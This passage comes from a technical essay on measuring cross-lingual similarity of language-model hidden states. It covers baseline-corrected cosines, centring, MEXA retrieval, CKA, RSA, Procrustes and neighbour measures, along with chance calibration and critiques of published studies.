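The simplest correction is to subtract the baseline, as Ethayarajh and *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* do. This removes anything that adds the same amount to every cosine at a layer. But it treats a gap of 0.05 as equally large whether the baseline is 0.90 or 0.40, and the shared vector doesn't only add to the scores, it also compresses them. Take the simple model from before, in which every state is a shared vector plus a difference of fixed length at right angles to it. If the differences of two translations have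 a cosine of $\rho$, and those of unrelated sentences have a cosine of 0, then

$$c = b + \rho\,(1 - b), \qquad\text{so}\qquad c - b = \rho\,(1 - b).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ at both layers, the difference is 0.05 at the layer with a baseline of 0.90 and 0.30 at the layer with a baseline of 0.40. The difference can therefore fall from one layer to another just because the shared vector has grown.

Rearranging the equation gives $\rho = (c-b)/(1-b)$, the share of the gap between $b$ and 1 that $c$ covers. In this model, this score is the cosine the translations would have without the shared vector, so layer A is the better aligned of the two. *BERTScore* (2019), a method that grades generated text by comparing its tokens' hidden states with those of a reference text, uses the same formula. Its baseline is the average score of a million random sentence pairs, and it rescales only to make the scores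 easier to read. Rescaling can't change which text scores higher within one layer, but it can change the order across layers because each layer has its own $b$. The formula also assumes that a matched pair could reach 1, which is doubtful for translations if the states also encode which language the text is in.

Dividing by the baseline has a hidden ceiling. Since no cosine exceeds 1, the ratio cannot exceed $1/b$, or 1.11 at layer A, however well the translations match. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval*, use a ratio with a different denominator. They divide the average cosine between an English input and its counterpart in language $x$ by the average cosine between different inputs in language $x$:

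$$S(\text{en}, x) = \frac{\text{mean } \cos(e_k, x_k)}{\text{mean } \cos(x_i, x_j),\ i \neq j}.$$

A value above 1 means the counterpart is closer than an average unrelated input in its own language. This is an averaged version of strong alignment.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gao and colleagues found that the ratio for the tokens of a question peaks about a third of the way up the network, while the ratio for the last input token levels off about halfway up. They infer that the model first encodes the question in a shared space and then retrieves the answer. But a growing shared vector moves any such ratio towards 1. For example, if translations have a cosine of 0.3 without the shared vector and unrelated sentences in one language have a cosine of 0.5, the ratio of the first to the second is 0.6. If the shared vector then makes up 80% of each state's squared length, the cosines become 0.86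 and 0.90 and the ratio becomes 0.96, even though the sentences have not moved relative to one another. Another of their analyses, which traces how far up the network each part of the input still contributes to the answer, is stronger evidence for the two phases.

A z-score divides the difference by $s$, the spread of the mismatched cosines. It measures how easily matched pairs can be told apart from mismatched ones, and a small change in it can greatly affect how often the translation ranks first. If the mismatched cosines followed a bell curve and every translation scored exactly the average $c$, the translation would rank first among 100 candidates about 54% of the time at layer A and 10% of the time at layer B. The weakness of the z-score is that $s$ depends on the inputs as well as the model. A more varied set of sentences, such as a mix of long and short ones, widens the spread and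 lowers the z-score without any change in how the model represents translations.

### What centring guarantees

Unlike the corrections so far, which adjust the scores, centring adjusts the vectors. It replaces each state $h_i$ with $v_i = h_i - \bar h$, where $\bar h$ is the average state of the sample at that layer. This treats whatever the sample has in common as irrelevant. If every sentence comes from a parliamentary debate, the average includes features of parliamentary debates, and centring removes those as well.

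Centred vectors always add up to zero, and this fixes their average similarity in advance. The squared length of their sum is

$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_i v_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i \cdot v_j.$$

If all $n$ centred vectors have length $L$, the first sum is $nL^2$. The second is $n(n-1)L^2$ times the average cosine between two different vectors, so that average must be

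$$-\frac{1}{n-1}.$$

If n vectors have equal length after their mean is subtracted, the average cosine between pairs is −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three vectors and about −0.001 for a thousand. When the lengths vary, the identity holds exactly only for dot products, but the average cosine usually stays close to zero. A centred plot in which random pairs average near zero at every layer is therefore not evidence about the model, because an untrained network would produce the same flat line.

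Centring two languages separately has a similar effect. The dot products between all the vectors of one language and all those of the other then sum to zero, so if the matched pairs average well above zero, the mismatched pairs must average slightly below it. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) centred 4,146 translated image descriptions this way in two models that take both pictures and text. The table below gives the averages over ten languages. Its last column is the share of inputs whose nearest candidate in the other language was the correct match.

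| Model | Vectors | Matched | Mismatched | Difference | Correct match nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | Raw | 0.775 | 0.565 | 0.210 | 97.1% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Centred by language | 0.648 | 0.0005 | 0.647 | 99.98% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Raw | 0.895 | 0.793 | 0.102 | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Centred by language | 0.689 | 0.0009 | 0.688 | 99.97% |

The mismatched cosine falls to almost zero because of the arithmetic. The matched cosine is informative because it could have fallen to zero but stays at 0.65 or above. Some of this similarity may come from the pictures, since both texts in a matched pair accompany the same picture.

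The raw difference can also mislead when comparing the two models. It makes InternVL look twice as well aligned as Qwen, but after centring, Qwen scores slightly higher. Qwen's raw scores had a higher baseline, which left less room for a difference.

### One mean or one mean per language

A researcher with hidden states from English and Chinese text can subtract one average computed over both languages or a separate average for each. Subtracting separate averages moves both languages' centres to the origin, which removes any distance between them, whereas subtracting a single average preserves that distance.

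Suppose the centres of two languages lie one unit from the global mean, on opposite sides. Each sentence differs from its language's centre by a vector of length 1 at right angles to the line between the centres. The cosine between two of these vectors is 0.6 for a sentence and its translation, and 0 for unrelated sentences.

| Pair | Global mean subtracted | Language means subtracted |
|---|---|---|
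| Unrelated, same language | 0.5 | 0 |
| Translation | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unrelated, different languages | −0.5 | 0 |

After global centring, a sentence is much closer to an unrelated sentence in the same language than to its translation. After centring by language, only meaning seems to affect similarity. Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. The second measures how well the arrangement of sentences within one language matches the arrangement within the other. It can't show that the layer is free of language identity, because centring by language removes that identity.

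The distance between languages that centring removes can be large. In the simple model, the share of the remaining room equals $\rho/(1 + g^2/2\delta^2)$, where $g$ is the distance between two languages' centres and $\delta$ is the distance of a typical sentence from its own language's centre. InternVL's raw scores give a share of 0.48, and centring by language gives $\rho = 0.65$, so $g$ would be about 0.8 times $\delta$.

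This component also affects the model's output. When Zheng and colleagues shifted InternVL's hidden states in layers 14 to 27 towards the English mean, by about 0.3% of their length, the model answered every Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese prompt in English.

Removing language identity from vectors is useful for matching documents across languages. *SHIFT* (2026), a method for multilingual search, describes two ways to do this. Libovický and colleagues proposed centring by language in 2020. A year later, Yang and colleagues proposed finding the dominant directions in each language's vectors and subtracting each vector's projection onto them. Neither procedure can support a claim that a layer was language-neutral before the procedure was applied.

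In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) avoided this circularity by standardising the states of all languages together at each layer of Llama 3.2 1B. They used 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. At the first, middle and last layers, 98% or 99% of the sentences in each language were closest to that language's average vector. Language identity is therefore present even in the middle of the network.

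This test cannot establish Martins and Dunn's further conclusion that language dominates content at every layer. Averaging thousands of sentences cancels their content and leaves what is specific to the language, so even a weak language component can determine which average a sentence is nearest to. Suppose two languages' averages lie 0.1 units either side of their midpoint, and each sentence differs from its language's average by one unit in a random direction. In this model's 2,048 dimensions, that random difference extends only about 0.02 units along the line between the averages. Almost every sentence would then be nearest to its own language's average, although language accounts for only about 1% of its squared distance from the midpoint. A better test of which factor is stronger would compare a sentence's similarity to its translation with its similarity to unrelated sentences in its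 own language.

### Coordinates, components and ranks

Subtracting a mean does nothing about coordinates that vary widely from token to token. Standardising deals with those by dividing each centred coordinate by its standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Standardising each coordinate assumes that all coordinates should have equal weight. It also makes the result depend on the model's coordinate axes, so rotating the residual stream would change the standardised cosines but not the raw ones.

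Timkey and van Schijndel compared standardisation with three alternatives in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, using human ratings of word similarity. Standardisation did best overall and failed to help only in BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean helped in most layers, but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still determined which pairs looked similar. Removing the mean and then the seven directions of greatest variation (the top principal components) generally worked, but it failed in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2, and the result depended heavily on how many components they removed. Replacing each vector's values with their ranks requires no corpus statistics and improved every layer of every model, though the gain was often smaller.

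Standardisation also changed how agreement with the human ratings varied across layers. With raw cosines, agreement fell towards the output, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that late layers lose general meaning as they specialise in prediction. After standardisation, the late layers agreed with the ratings at least as well as the middle layers did. This shows that the cosine can decline without a loss of information about meaning. However, the result covers English words in four older models, so it does not establish that the late decline for translations is also an artefact.

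Removing the top components from multilingual data can remove the difference between languages. If the sample mixes two languages, the direction between their mean vectors may well be one of the directions of greatest variation, and removing it has much the same effect as centring each language separately. The researcher should check what a component encodes before discarding it.

Whitening goes further than standardisation by giving the states equal variance in every direction, including directions that combine several coordinates. This prevents a few directions from dominating, but it also magnifies directions in which the states barely differ, where much of the variation may be noise. Whitening also requires far more inputs than dimensions. Whitening 1,000 sentences in a 4,096-dimensional space by their own statistics makes the cosine between any two exactly −1/999, even when one is a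 translation of the other, because there are enough dimensions to place every sentence at the same distance from all the others.

### Retrieval accuracy and MEXA

Another approach is to ignore the size of the cosines and ask how often the translation is the nearest candidate. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, apply a strict version of this test. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cosine at one layer between sentence $i$ in some language and sentence $j$ in English. The score for $n$ translated pairs is the share of pairs that beat every mismatched pair involving either of their two sentences:

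$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big(c_{ii} > \max_{j \neq i}\{c_{ij},\, c_{ji}\}\Big).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the cosines were random, each pair would succeed with probability $1/(2n-1)$, or 0.5% for 100 pairs. The chance of five or more successes out of 100 would then be 0.00016, so a small sample is enough to show that a result is unlikely to be due to chance.

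This score depends only on the order of the cosines, so it doesn't change if they all shift by a constant or are compressed into a narrow band without being reordered. This makes layers with very different baselines comparable, provided the candidates are the same. The absolute score still depends on how many candidates there are and how easily they are confused. Near 100%, the score also stops being informative, because a layer that barely separates the translations from the other candidates scores the same as one that separates them widely.

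Hubs, vectors that are close to a great many others, can still lower the score by displacing the correct translation as nearest neighbour. Kargaran and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in saying that the method avoids this problem because it does not use the cosine values themselves. Zheng and colleagues' results show that geometry unrelated to the content of individual sentences affects retrieval. For Hindi in InternVL, retrieval found the correct match 88.5% of the time with raw vectors and 99.97% of the time after centring by language.

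The main evidence for MEXA is that its scores predict how well models perform in different languages. Kargaran and colleagues averaged the scores over all layers and compared them with performance in each language on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The correlation averaged 0.90 across nine models and two sets of translations. On Belebele, a reading comprehension test, MEXA's correlation with performance was 0.93 for Gemma 1 and 0.84 for Llama 1, compared with 0.77 and 0.65 for the raw cosine between translations. The raw cosine did worse partly because it measured something other than translation. In languages where translations had a high cosine with English sentences, unrelated sentences tended to as well, with correlations above 0.90 in both models. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025), which presents a rival method, also reports that MEXA correlated at 0.91 with multilingual performance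 and at 0.81 with how well abilities transfer between languages.

Results are less uniform for recent models. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 alignment scores on 44 languages. Its retrieval score uses the same weighted average of tokens as MEXA but takes the best layer instead of the mean over layers. This score's correlation with Belebele accuracy was about 0.90 or higher for Qwen3 and Ministral 3, but only about 0.70 for Gemma 3. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3, raw cosine correlated more strongly with accuracy than retrieval did (0.82 against 0.69). Al Ali and colleagues also tried two refinements that compare each cosine with those of the sentences' nearest neighbours, one by subtraction and one by division. Both refinements predicted performance almost exactly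 as well as plain retrieval.

Even a correlation of 0.90 does not establish what the score measures. A language with plenty of training data is likely to have both well-aligned states and good benchmark results, so the two would correlate across languages even if alignment had no effect on the results.

### Choosing the mismatched pairs

Every score above except the raw cosine depends on mismatched pairs, and choosing them carelessly can produce a gap between matched and mismatched scores that has little to do with meaning. Ideally, the two groups differ only in whether the paired sentences share a meaning. Pairing each English sentence with the translation of a different sentence from the same set is a good start, because both groups then contain the same sentences and languages. However, a long sentence usually has a long translation, while a randomly chosen partner may be short. Shuffling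 only among sentences of similar length solves this. Both groups must also use the same template, because an instruction included only in the matched pairs would raise only their scores.

Topic and genre affect similarity scores. *RECOM* (2026) applied BERTScore to answers to Reddit questions. The raw scores were 85.3% to 86.6%, only slightly above the 84.2% for mismatched answers. After BERTScore's standard rescaling, the real answers scored 20% to 27%, but the mismatched answers still scored 13.8% rather than zero, because the standard baseline comes from random web sentences, which have less in common than two Reddit replies do. More than half of the lowest rescaled score for real answers therefore reflected the kind of text rather than the right answer. *RECOM* also regressed each gap in score on the two texts' word counts, a check that studies can use when they cannot match lengths exactly.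 Length explained about 7% of the variation for BERTScore and 4% for a cosine between whole-text vectors.

A harder baseline uses texts that are nearly identical. In one score that Al Ali and colleagues tested, a passage followed by the correct answer must be closer to its own translation than to the same translated passage followed by a wrong answer, so topic, names and most of the wording cannot help. This score's correlation with Belebele accuracy ranged from 0.13 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 to 0.90 in the base version of Ministral 3. Ordinary retrieval with the same last-token states gave correlations of 0.60 to 0.94. A model's states can evidently distinguish unrelated sentences well but barely reflect a difference of one answer.

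Comparing a sentence's translation with an unrelated sentence in the original language tests whether meaning affects similarity more than language does. *Steering beyond Language* (2026), which studied text vectors taken from language models without further training, found that the unrelated sentence was closer to the original than the translation was in 36.2% of comparisons.

Researchers can also use an untrained model as the baseline. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports similarities between languages relative to randomly initialised networks. This removes the similarity that comes from the architecture and shared tokens rather than from learning. The correction matters because, in the English and Finnish experiments, even the untrained model gave translations a clearly higher cosine than random pairs, probably because translations share names.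 But an untrained model lacks the anisotropy that training adds, so researchers still need to use mismatched pairs in the trained model as well.

The choice of text can also distort the scores. Kargaran and colleagues found that MEXA scores based on Bible verses correlated with benchmark performance at 0.88 when they averaged over tokens, but at about 0.77 when they used last-token states. They suspect that this is because models have memorised the verses, so the last-token state encodes the next word of the verse.

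### Uncertainty and the scale of the plot

With 100 translated pairs, a researcher can form 9,900 mismatched pairs, but these are not independent, because each sentence appears in 99 of them. A sentence that is similar to every other sentence raises all 99 scores. Suppose the mismatched cosines have a standard deviation of 0.10, and half of their variance comes from some sentences scoring higher overall than others, in equal parts for the two languages. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.001 for the baseline, but the correct figure is about 0.007.

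Resampling the translated sentence pairs, instead of the pairwise similarities, gives reliable error bars. The researcher draws 100 translated pairs at random with replacement, recomputes the matched average, the baseline and the corrected score from that sample, and repeats this a few thousand times. If a sentence is drawn twice, its two copies must not count as a mismatched pair. Using the same draw for all layers shows how uncertain the difference between two layers is, which separate error bars do not. If several sentences come from one article, the researcher should draw whole articles. Zheng and colleagues similarly resample whole images when measuring how often their models mention absent objects, because each image has descriptions in ten languages.

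Some plots also stretch each model's curve so that its lowest layer is 0 and its highest is 1:

$$\frac{x_\ell - \min_k x_k}{\max_k x_k - \min_k x_k}.$$

This preserves the position of the peak but makes its size impossible to compare between models. If the difference between matched and mismatched cosines is 0.01 at the lowest layer and 0.02 at the highest in one model, and goes from 0.10 to 0.60 in another, both models produce a curve from 0 to 1. The two curves can coincide even though, at the peak, the second model separates translations from unrelated sentences thirty times as widely as the first. A curve that is flat except for noise also gains a peak of height 1. Plotting the matched average and the baseline in their original units, alongside the corrected score, avoids both problems.

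## What do measures other than cosine similarity compare?

The scores so far all start from the cosine between a state and its counterpart, which measures how similar their directions are. Other measures compare the pattern of similarities within one set of states to the pattern within another, so they can detect that two sets have the same shape even if they lie in different parts of the space.

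### Identical shape with a cosine of zero

Suppose four English sentences and their German and French translations have these hidden states at some layer:

| Sentence | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| B | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| C | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) |
| D | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

The German states are the English ones rotated by 90 degrees, so the distances between sentences are the same in both languages. But each German state is perpendicular to its English counterpart, so the cosine between them is 0. Mismatched pairs also average 0, so comparing matched pairs with that baseline would not reveal the match. Centring would not reveal it either, because both sets already have their mean at the origin.

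The French states come from halving the first coordinate of each English state and doubling the second. Each French state has a cosine of 0.8 with its English counterpart, but the arrangement has changed. A's nearest neighbour is B in English and D in French. Cosine similarity rates the French states as much more similar to the English ones than the German states are, whereas a measure of shape should rate the German states as more similar.

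### Five measures of shape

In the formulas below, $X$ and $Y$ are matrices of centred hidden states, with one row per input and the inputs in the same order. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Linear CKA compares the dot products between every two inputs in one set with the corresponding dot products in the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks:

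$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

CKA is the cosine between the two tables of dot products, with each table read as one long list of numbers. Sentence A's row is 5, 3, −5, −3 in the English table and 5, −3, −5, 3 in the French one. Multiplying the two rows entry by entry gives 25 − 9 + 25 − 9 = 32, and the squares of either row add up to 68. The other rows give the same totals, so the CKA of English and French is 32/68, or 0.47. The German table is identical to the English one, so their CKA is 1.

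Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, uses distances instead of dot products. It lists the distance between every two inputs in each set and computes a rank correlation between the lists:

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \text{Spearman}\big(\{d(x_i,x_j)\}_{i<j},\ \{d(y_i,y_j)\}_{i<j}\big).$$

In English, sentence A is 2 units from B, 4 from D and 4.47 from C. In French, A is 4 units from B and 2 from D. Over all six pairs of sentences, the rank correlation with the English distances is 0.5 for French and 1 for German.

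Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings one set as close as possible to the other, and measures what distance remains:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q}\,\lVert X - YQ\rVert_F.$$

The formula $1 - d/\lVert Y\rVert_F$ converts this distance to a score. The German states rotate exactly onto the English ones and score 1. The best rotation leaves the French states a total distance of 2.83 from the English ones, so they score 0.37. Unlike CKA and RSA, this method also produces the rotation, which researchers can apply to new sentences.

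Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows much more than rotation. It chooses a weighted sum of the coordinates in each set so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across inputs,

$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,v}\ \text{corr}(Xw,\ Yv),$$

then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. French scores a perfect 1, because each English coordinate is a fixed multiple of the French one. Two common variants are SVCCA, which first discards directions with little variance, and PWCCA, which gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the original states.

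Mutual nearest neighbours, the last of the five, uses only the identity of each input's $k$ nearest neighbours. If $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ are the neighbours of input $i$ in the two sets, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

With $k = 1$, German scores 1 and French scores 0.

### What each measure ignores

The measures give different results for French because they are unaffected by different changes to a set of states. The table shows what happens to each score when only one of the two sets changes.

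| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Shift | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched cosine | Changes | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Same, if centred | Changes |
| CCA | Same | Same | Same, if centred | Same |
| RSA, ordinary distance | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| Procrustes | Same | Same only if both sets are first scaled to one size | Same, if centred | Changes |
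| Mutual nearest neighbours, ordinary distance | Same | Same | Same | Changes |

The entries for CKA and CCA follow Kornblith and colleagues, and *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) gives the same results for RSA under rotation and scaling. Many studies use cosine distance to compute RSA or the neighbour score. A shift then changes the result, so anisotropy can still distort it. Another common version of RSA uses one minus the correlation between two states' coordinates. This version is not exactly invariant to rotation, because it subtracts each state's average coordinate, which depends on the choice of axes.

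Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure should not ignore all invertible linear maps, even though a network can often undo such a map in its next layer of weights. One reason is that training responds more strongly to directions in which the states vary a lot, so the amount of variation in each direction carries information. They also prove that once the states have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, any measure ignoring these maps gives the same score to all sets of linearly independent states. With 1,000 sentences and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, CCA would score sentences and their translations the same even if the translations were shuffled.

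More permissive measures also did worse at recovering known differences between models. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 vision models to test whether each measure rated models from the same family, meaning those with the same architecture and training method, as more alike than models from different families. The gap between within-family and between-family similarity, divided by the typical spread of the scores, was 3.95 for RSA, 3.91 for CKA, 2.96 for Procrustes, 1.55 for PWCCA and 1.02 for SVCCA. A measure that detects differences in design well is not necessarily good at detecting shared meaning, which models of different design might have in common.

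Correlation-based scores like RSA are also unaffected by linear rescaling of the distances. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, used RSA to compare vectors for 21 emotions in twelve models. Five model families agreed closely, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92, but the base version of Gemma-3 1B correlated at only about 0.20 with every other model. Its states were extremely anisotropic, with an average cosine of 0.997. Jeong points out that rescaling each model's distances to the same average and spread cannot fix the low correlations, because multiplying the distances by a positive number and adding a constant leaves Pearson and Spearman correlations unchanged.

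A correction has to change the vectors before the distances are computed. Jeong had already subtracted the average of the 21 emotion vectors, so a simple offset does not explain the low correlation. A few dominant coordinates might explain it, and standardising them could test this. Another possible explanation is that the model arranges emotions differently.

### Chance similarity grows with the width of the vectors

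Scores that compare the shapes of two sets of vectors, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), need a baseline as much as cosine similarity does. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, ICML 2026) shows that CKA can be high for two unrelated sets, and that it rises with the number of coordinates.

Take two unrelated sets, each with $n$ states made of $d$ independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. In each table of dot products, a state's product with itself is about $d$. Its product with any other state averages 0, with variance $d$. When we multiply the two tables entry by entry, the products for different states cancel on average, but the $n$ diagonal entries contribute $nd^2$. The squared entries of either table add up to about $nd^2 + n^2d$. The expected score is therefore about

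$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d} = \frac{d}{d+n}.$$

With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 inputs, unrelated sets of states score 4,096/5,096, or 0.80. With 10,000 inputs they still score 0.29. This happens because the diagonal of each set's similarity matrix compares every state with itself, so those entries are high in both sets however we pair the inputs.

CKA is still inflated when the representations really are similar. In this model, 1,000 inputs give a CKA of about 0.85 when unlimited data would give 0.25. Calculating the share of the remaining room, as in the previous section, recovers the right value: (0.853 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804) = 0.25.

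Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level. In the formula, $d$ is replaced by an effective number of directions, which is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. If that number is 50, chance CKA for 1,000 inputs is about 0.05. The effective number can differ between layers even though all layers have the same width, so uncorrected CKA can rise and fall across layers only because the chance level does.

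Neighbour scores have a much lower chance level. If the neighbours in two sets are unrelated, each of an input's $k$ neighbours in one set has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of being among its $k$ neighbours in the other. The expected score is therefore

$$\frac{k}{n-1},$$

or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, whatever the width. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, RSA also stayed near 0 for unrelated sets. It leaves out the diagonal, because it only uses distances between different inputs.

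### Choosing the best pair of layers

Researchers who compare two models often don't know which layers correspond, so they compute a score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 scores, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is well above their average. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they can seem more similar.

Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of models whose layers contained only unrelated random numbers. The highest CKA between a layer of one model and a layer of the other was greater for 128-layer models than for two-layer models. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of the 4 scores for the two-layer models would average about 1 standard deviation above the mean, and the highest of the 16,384 scores for the 128-layer models would average about 4. Neighbouring layers in real models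 resemble each other, so the highest chance score should rise less with depth, but it still rises.

Permutation calibration corrects for both width and depth. The researcher keeps one set fixed, shuffles the order of the inputs in the other, recomputes the score, and repeats this at least 200 times. Shuffling destroys the pairing but leaves each set's width, anisotropy and effective number of directions as they were. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of the results exceed, the calibrated score is

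$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

When a study reports the best score across layers, each shuffle must apply to all layers at once, and the researcher must again compare all pairs of layers and keep the highest score. Repeating this shows the range of best scores that chance can produce. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest score still inflates the result.

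CKA can also be corrected analytically. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses a version that removes the diagonal's contribution, and Gröger and colleagues found that it nearly matches their calibrated CKA. This correction doesn't account for choosing the best layer. Shuffling is valid only if the inputs are interchangeable, so sentences from one article have to stay together, as they do in resampling.

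### The Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses

The Platonic representation hypothesis, from Huh and colleagues, is that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from text and others from images. Part of the evidence is that better language models have representations more similar to those of vision models. But better models also tend to be wider and deeper, and width and depth both increase the raw similarity scores.

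Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 captioned images, using 204 pairs of language and vision models. For each measure, they correlated the best-layer score with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
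| Procrustes (48 model pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, most of the apparent convergence in overall shape disappears, while agreement about neighbours keeps growing with capability. Neighbour agreement also remained after calibration for video and text, though it grew with language-model capability only when the video models were large. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, which they call the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic representation hypothesis, since representations with the same overall shape would also have the same neighbours.

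The models were still similar in overall shape after calibration. All 204 pairs were more similar than chance at the 5% level, on both CKA and neighbours. The increase in CKA with capability largely disappeared, though the result is less clear than the paper's summary of "no systematic increase" suggests. Linear CKA still has a correlation of 0.45 with capability after calibration, while unbiased CKA, which differs only in how it corrects for sample size, has none.

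Gröger and colleagues also conclude that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. The conclusion about distances rests on a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs as similar. Its raw scores were near 1, and calibration reduced them to about 0. But if the cut-off is so tight that no two different inputs count as similar, each model's similarity table has ones on the diagonal and values near 0 everywhere else. Any two models would then have a raw score near 1 and a calibrated score near 0, whether or not they agreed about distances. The raw scores suggest that this happened, so the conclusion about distances is poorly supported.

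### CKA as a replacement for mean-pooled cosine

The chance level of CKA also undermines Mitra and Kumar's proposal to use it instead of the cosine between averages, which depends on text length. For each sentence and its translation, they compute CKA over the tokens spelled the same in both, without averaging hidden states. In Mistral-7B, the mean score is 0.9997 for both English-French and English-German, which they take as evidence of genuine, nearly complete convergence.

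Here $n$ is the number of shared tokens, which can be as low as three, and $d$ is 4,096. Unrelated random vectors would score 4,096/4,099, or 0.9993, with three tokens and 0.998 with ten. Real states have fewer effective directions, so their chance level could be lower, for example 0.94 with 50 effective directions and three tokens. Shuffling the tokens could show whether a score exceeds chance for longer sentences, but three tokens have only six possible orders, so even the best possible result would occur by chance one time in six.

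It is unclear whether Mitra and Kumar centred the states. Kornblith and colleagues assume centred columns, but Mitra and Kumar give the formula without a centring step and describe CKA as not invariant to shifts, which is true only without centring. If they did not centre, anisotropy would push the score towards 1. For example, if all states have the same length and any two tokens in a sentence have a cosine of 0.9, both tables of dot products have the same value along the diagonal and 0.9 times that value everywhere else. The CKA is then 1 whatever the sentences mean.

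They say that this lack of invariance suits their purpose, because the shared vector is the shift they want to ignore. But ignoring a shift requires a measure that is invariant to it. Elsewhere they wrongly state that CKA is invariant to invertible linear maps and that a shift is one of these. Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to lack this invariance, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* also notes, and a shift is not a linear map because it moves the origin.

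Their simulation has the same problem. It compares a text of 100 random vectors with texts of 100 to 333, and CKA stays flat as the difference in length grows. The comparison needs equal numbers of vectors, so it presumably uses 100 from each text every time. The expected CKA is then about 0.98, with or without centring, even though the vectors share only an offset. CKA may therefore stay flat because it is already near its maximum.

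Length also affects CKA, because its chance level falls as the number of shared tokens rises. In the code models, the scores range from 0.52 in a Python-trained version of CodeLlama-7B to 0.997 in CodeLlama-13B. Without a shuffled baseline, nobody can tell how much of this range reflects the programs' content. Comparing only identically spelled tokens also brings back the problem of shared names and numbers.

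Computing CKA over thousands of sentences, with one vector per sentence, would lower the chance level. But if those vectors are averages, sentence length could still give both languages' vectors a similar shape, so sentences should again be shuffled only with others of similar length.

### What shared neighbours can have in common

Nearest-neighbour scores avoid most of the inflation, but a score far above chance can still reflect something superficial. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) uses last-token states from 24 language models to compare the ten nearest neighbours of each of 2,048 web texts. If the neighbours were random, the expected agreement would be 10/2,047, or about 0.005, and a score above 0.02 would be practically impossible. For every pair of models, agreement was higher between layers at similar relative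 depths than between other layers.

In one example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours for an article about ice climbing. The neighbours included a report of criminal charges in Sweden and a quiz about a baking programme, and many ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six neighbours, but none of Llama's ten at layer 30 were among its ten at layer 10.

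Wolfram and Schein also tried random strings of letters, numbers and punctuation. Early and late layers of different models still agreed, but middle layers did not. The agreement arose because strings with the same last few characters were neighbours in both models. When one model read English book passages and the other read the German translations, agreement was much weaker than within one language and was strongest in the middle layers. Agreement across languages is better evidence of shared meaning, since translations rarely end in the same characters.

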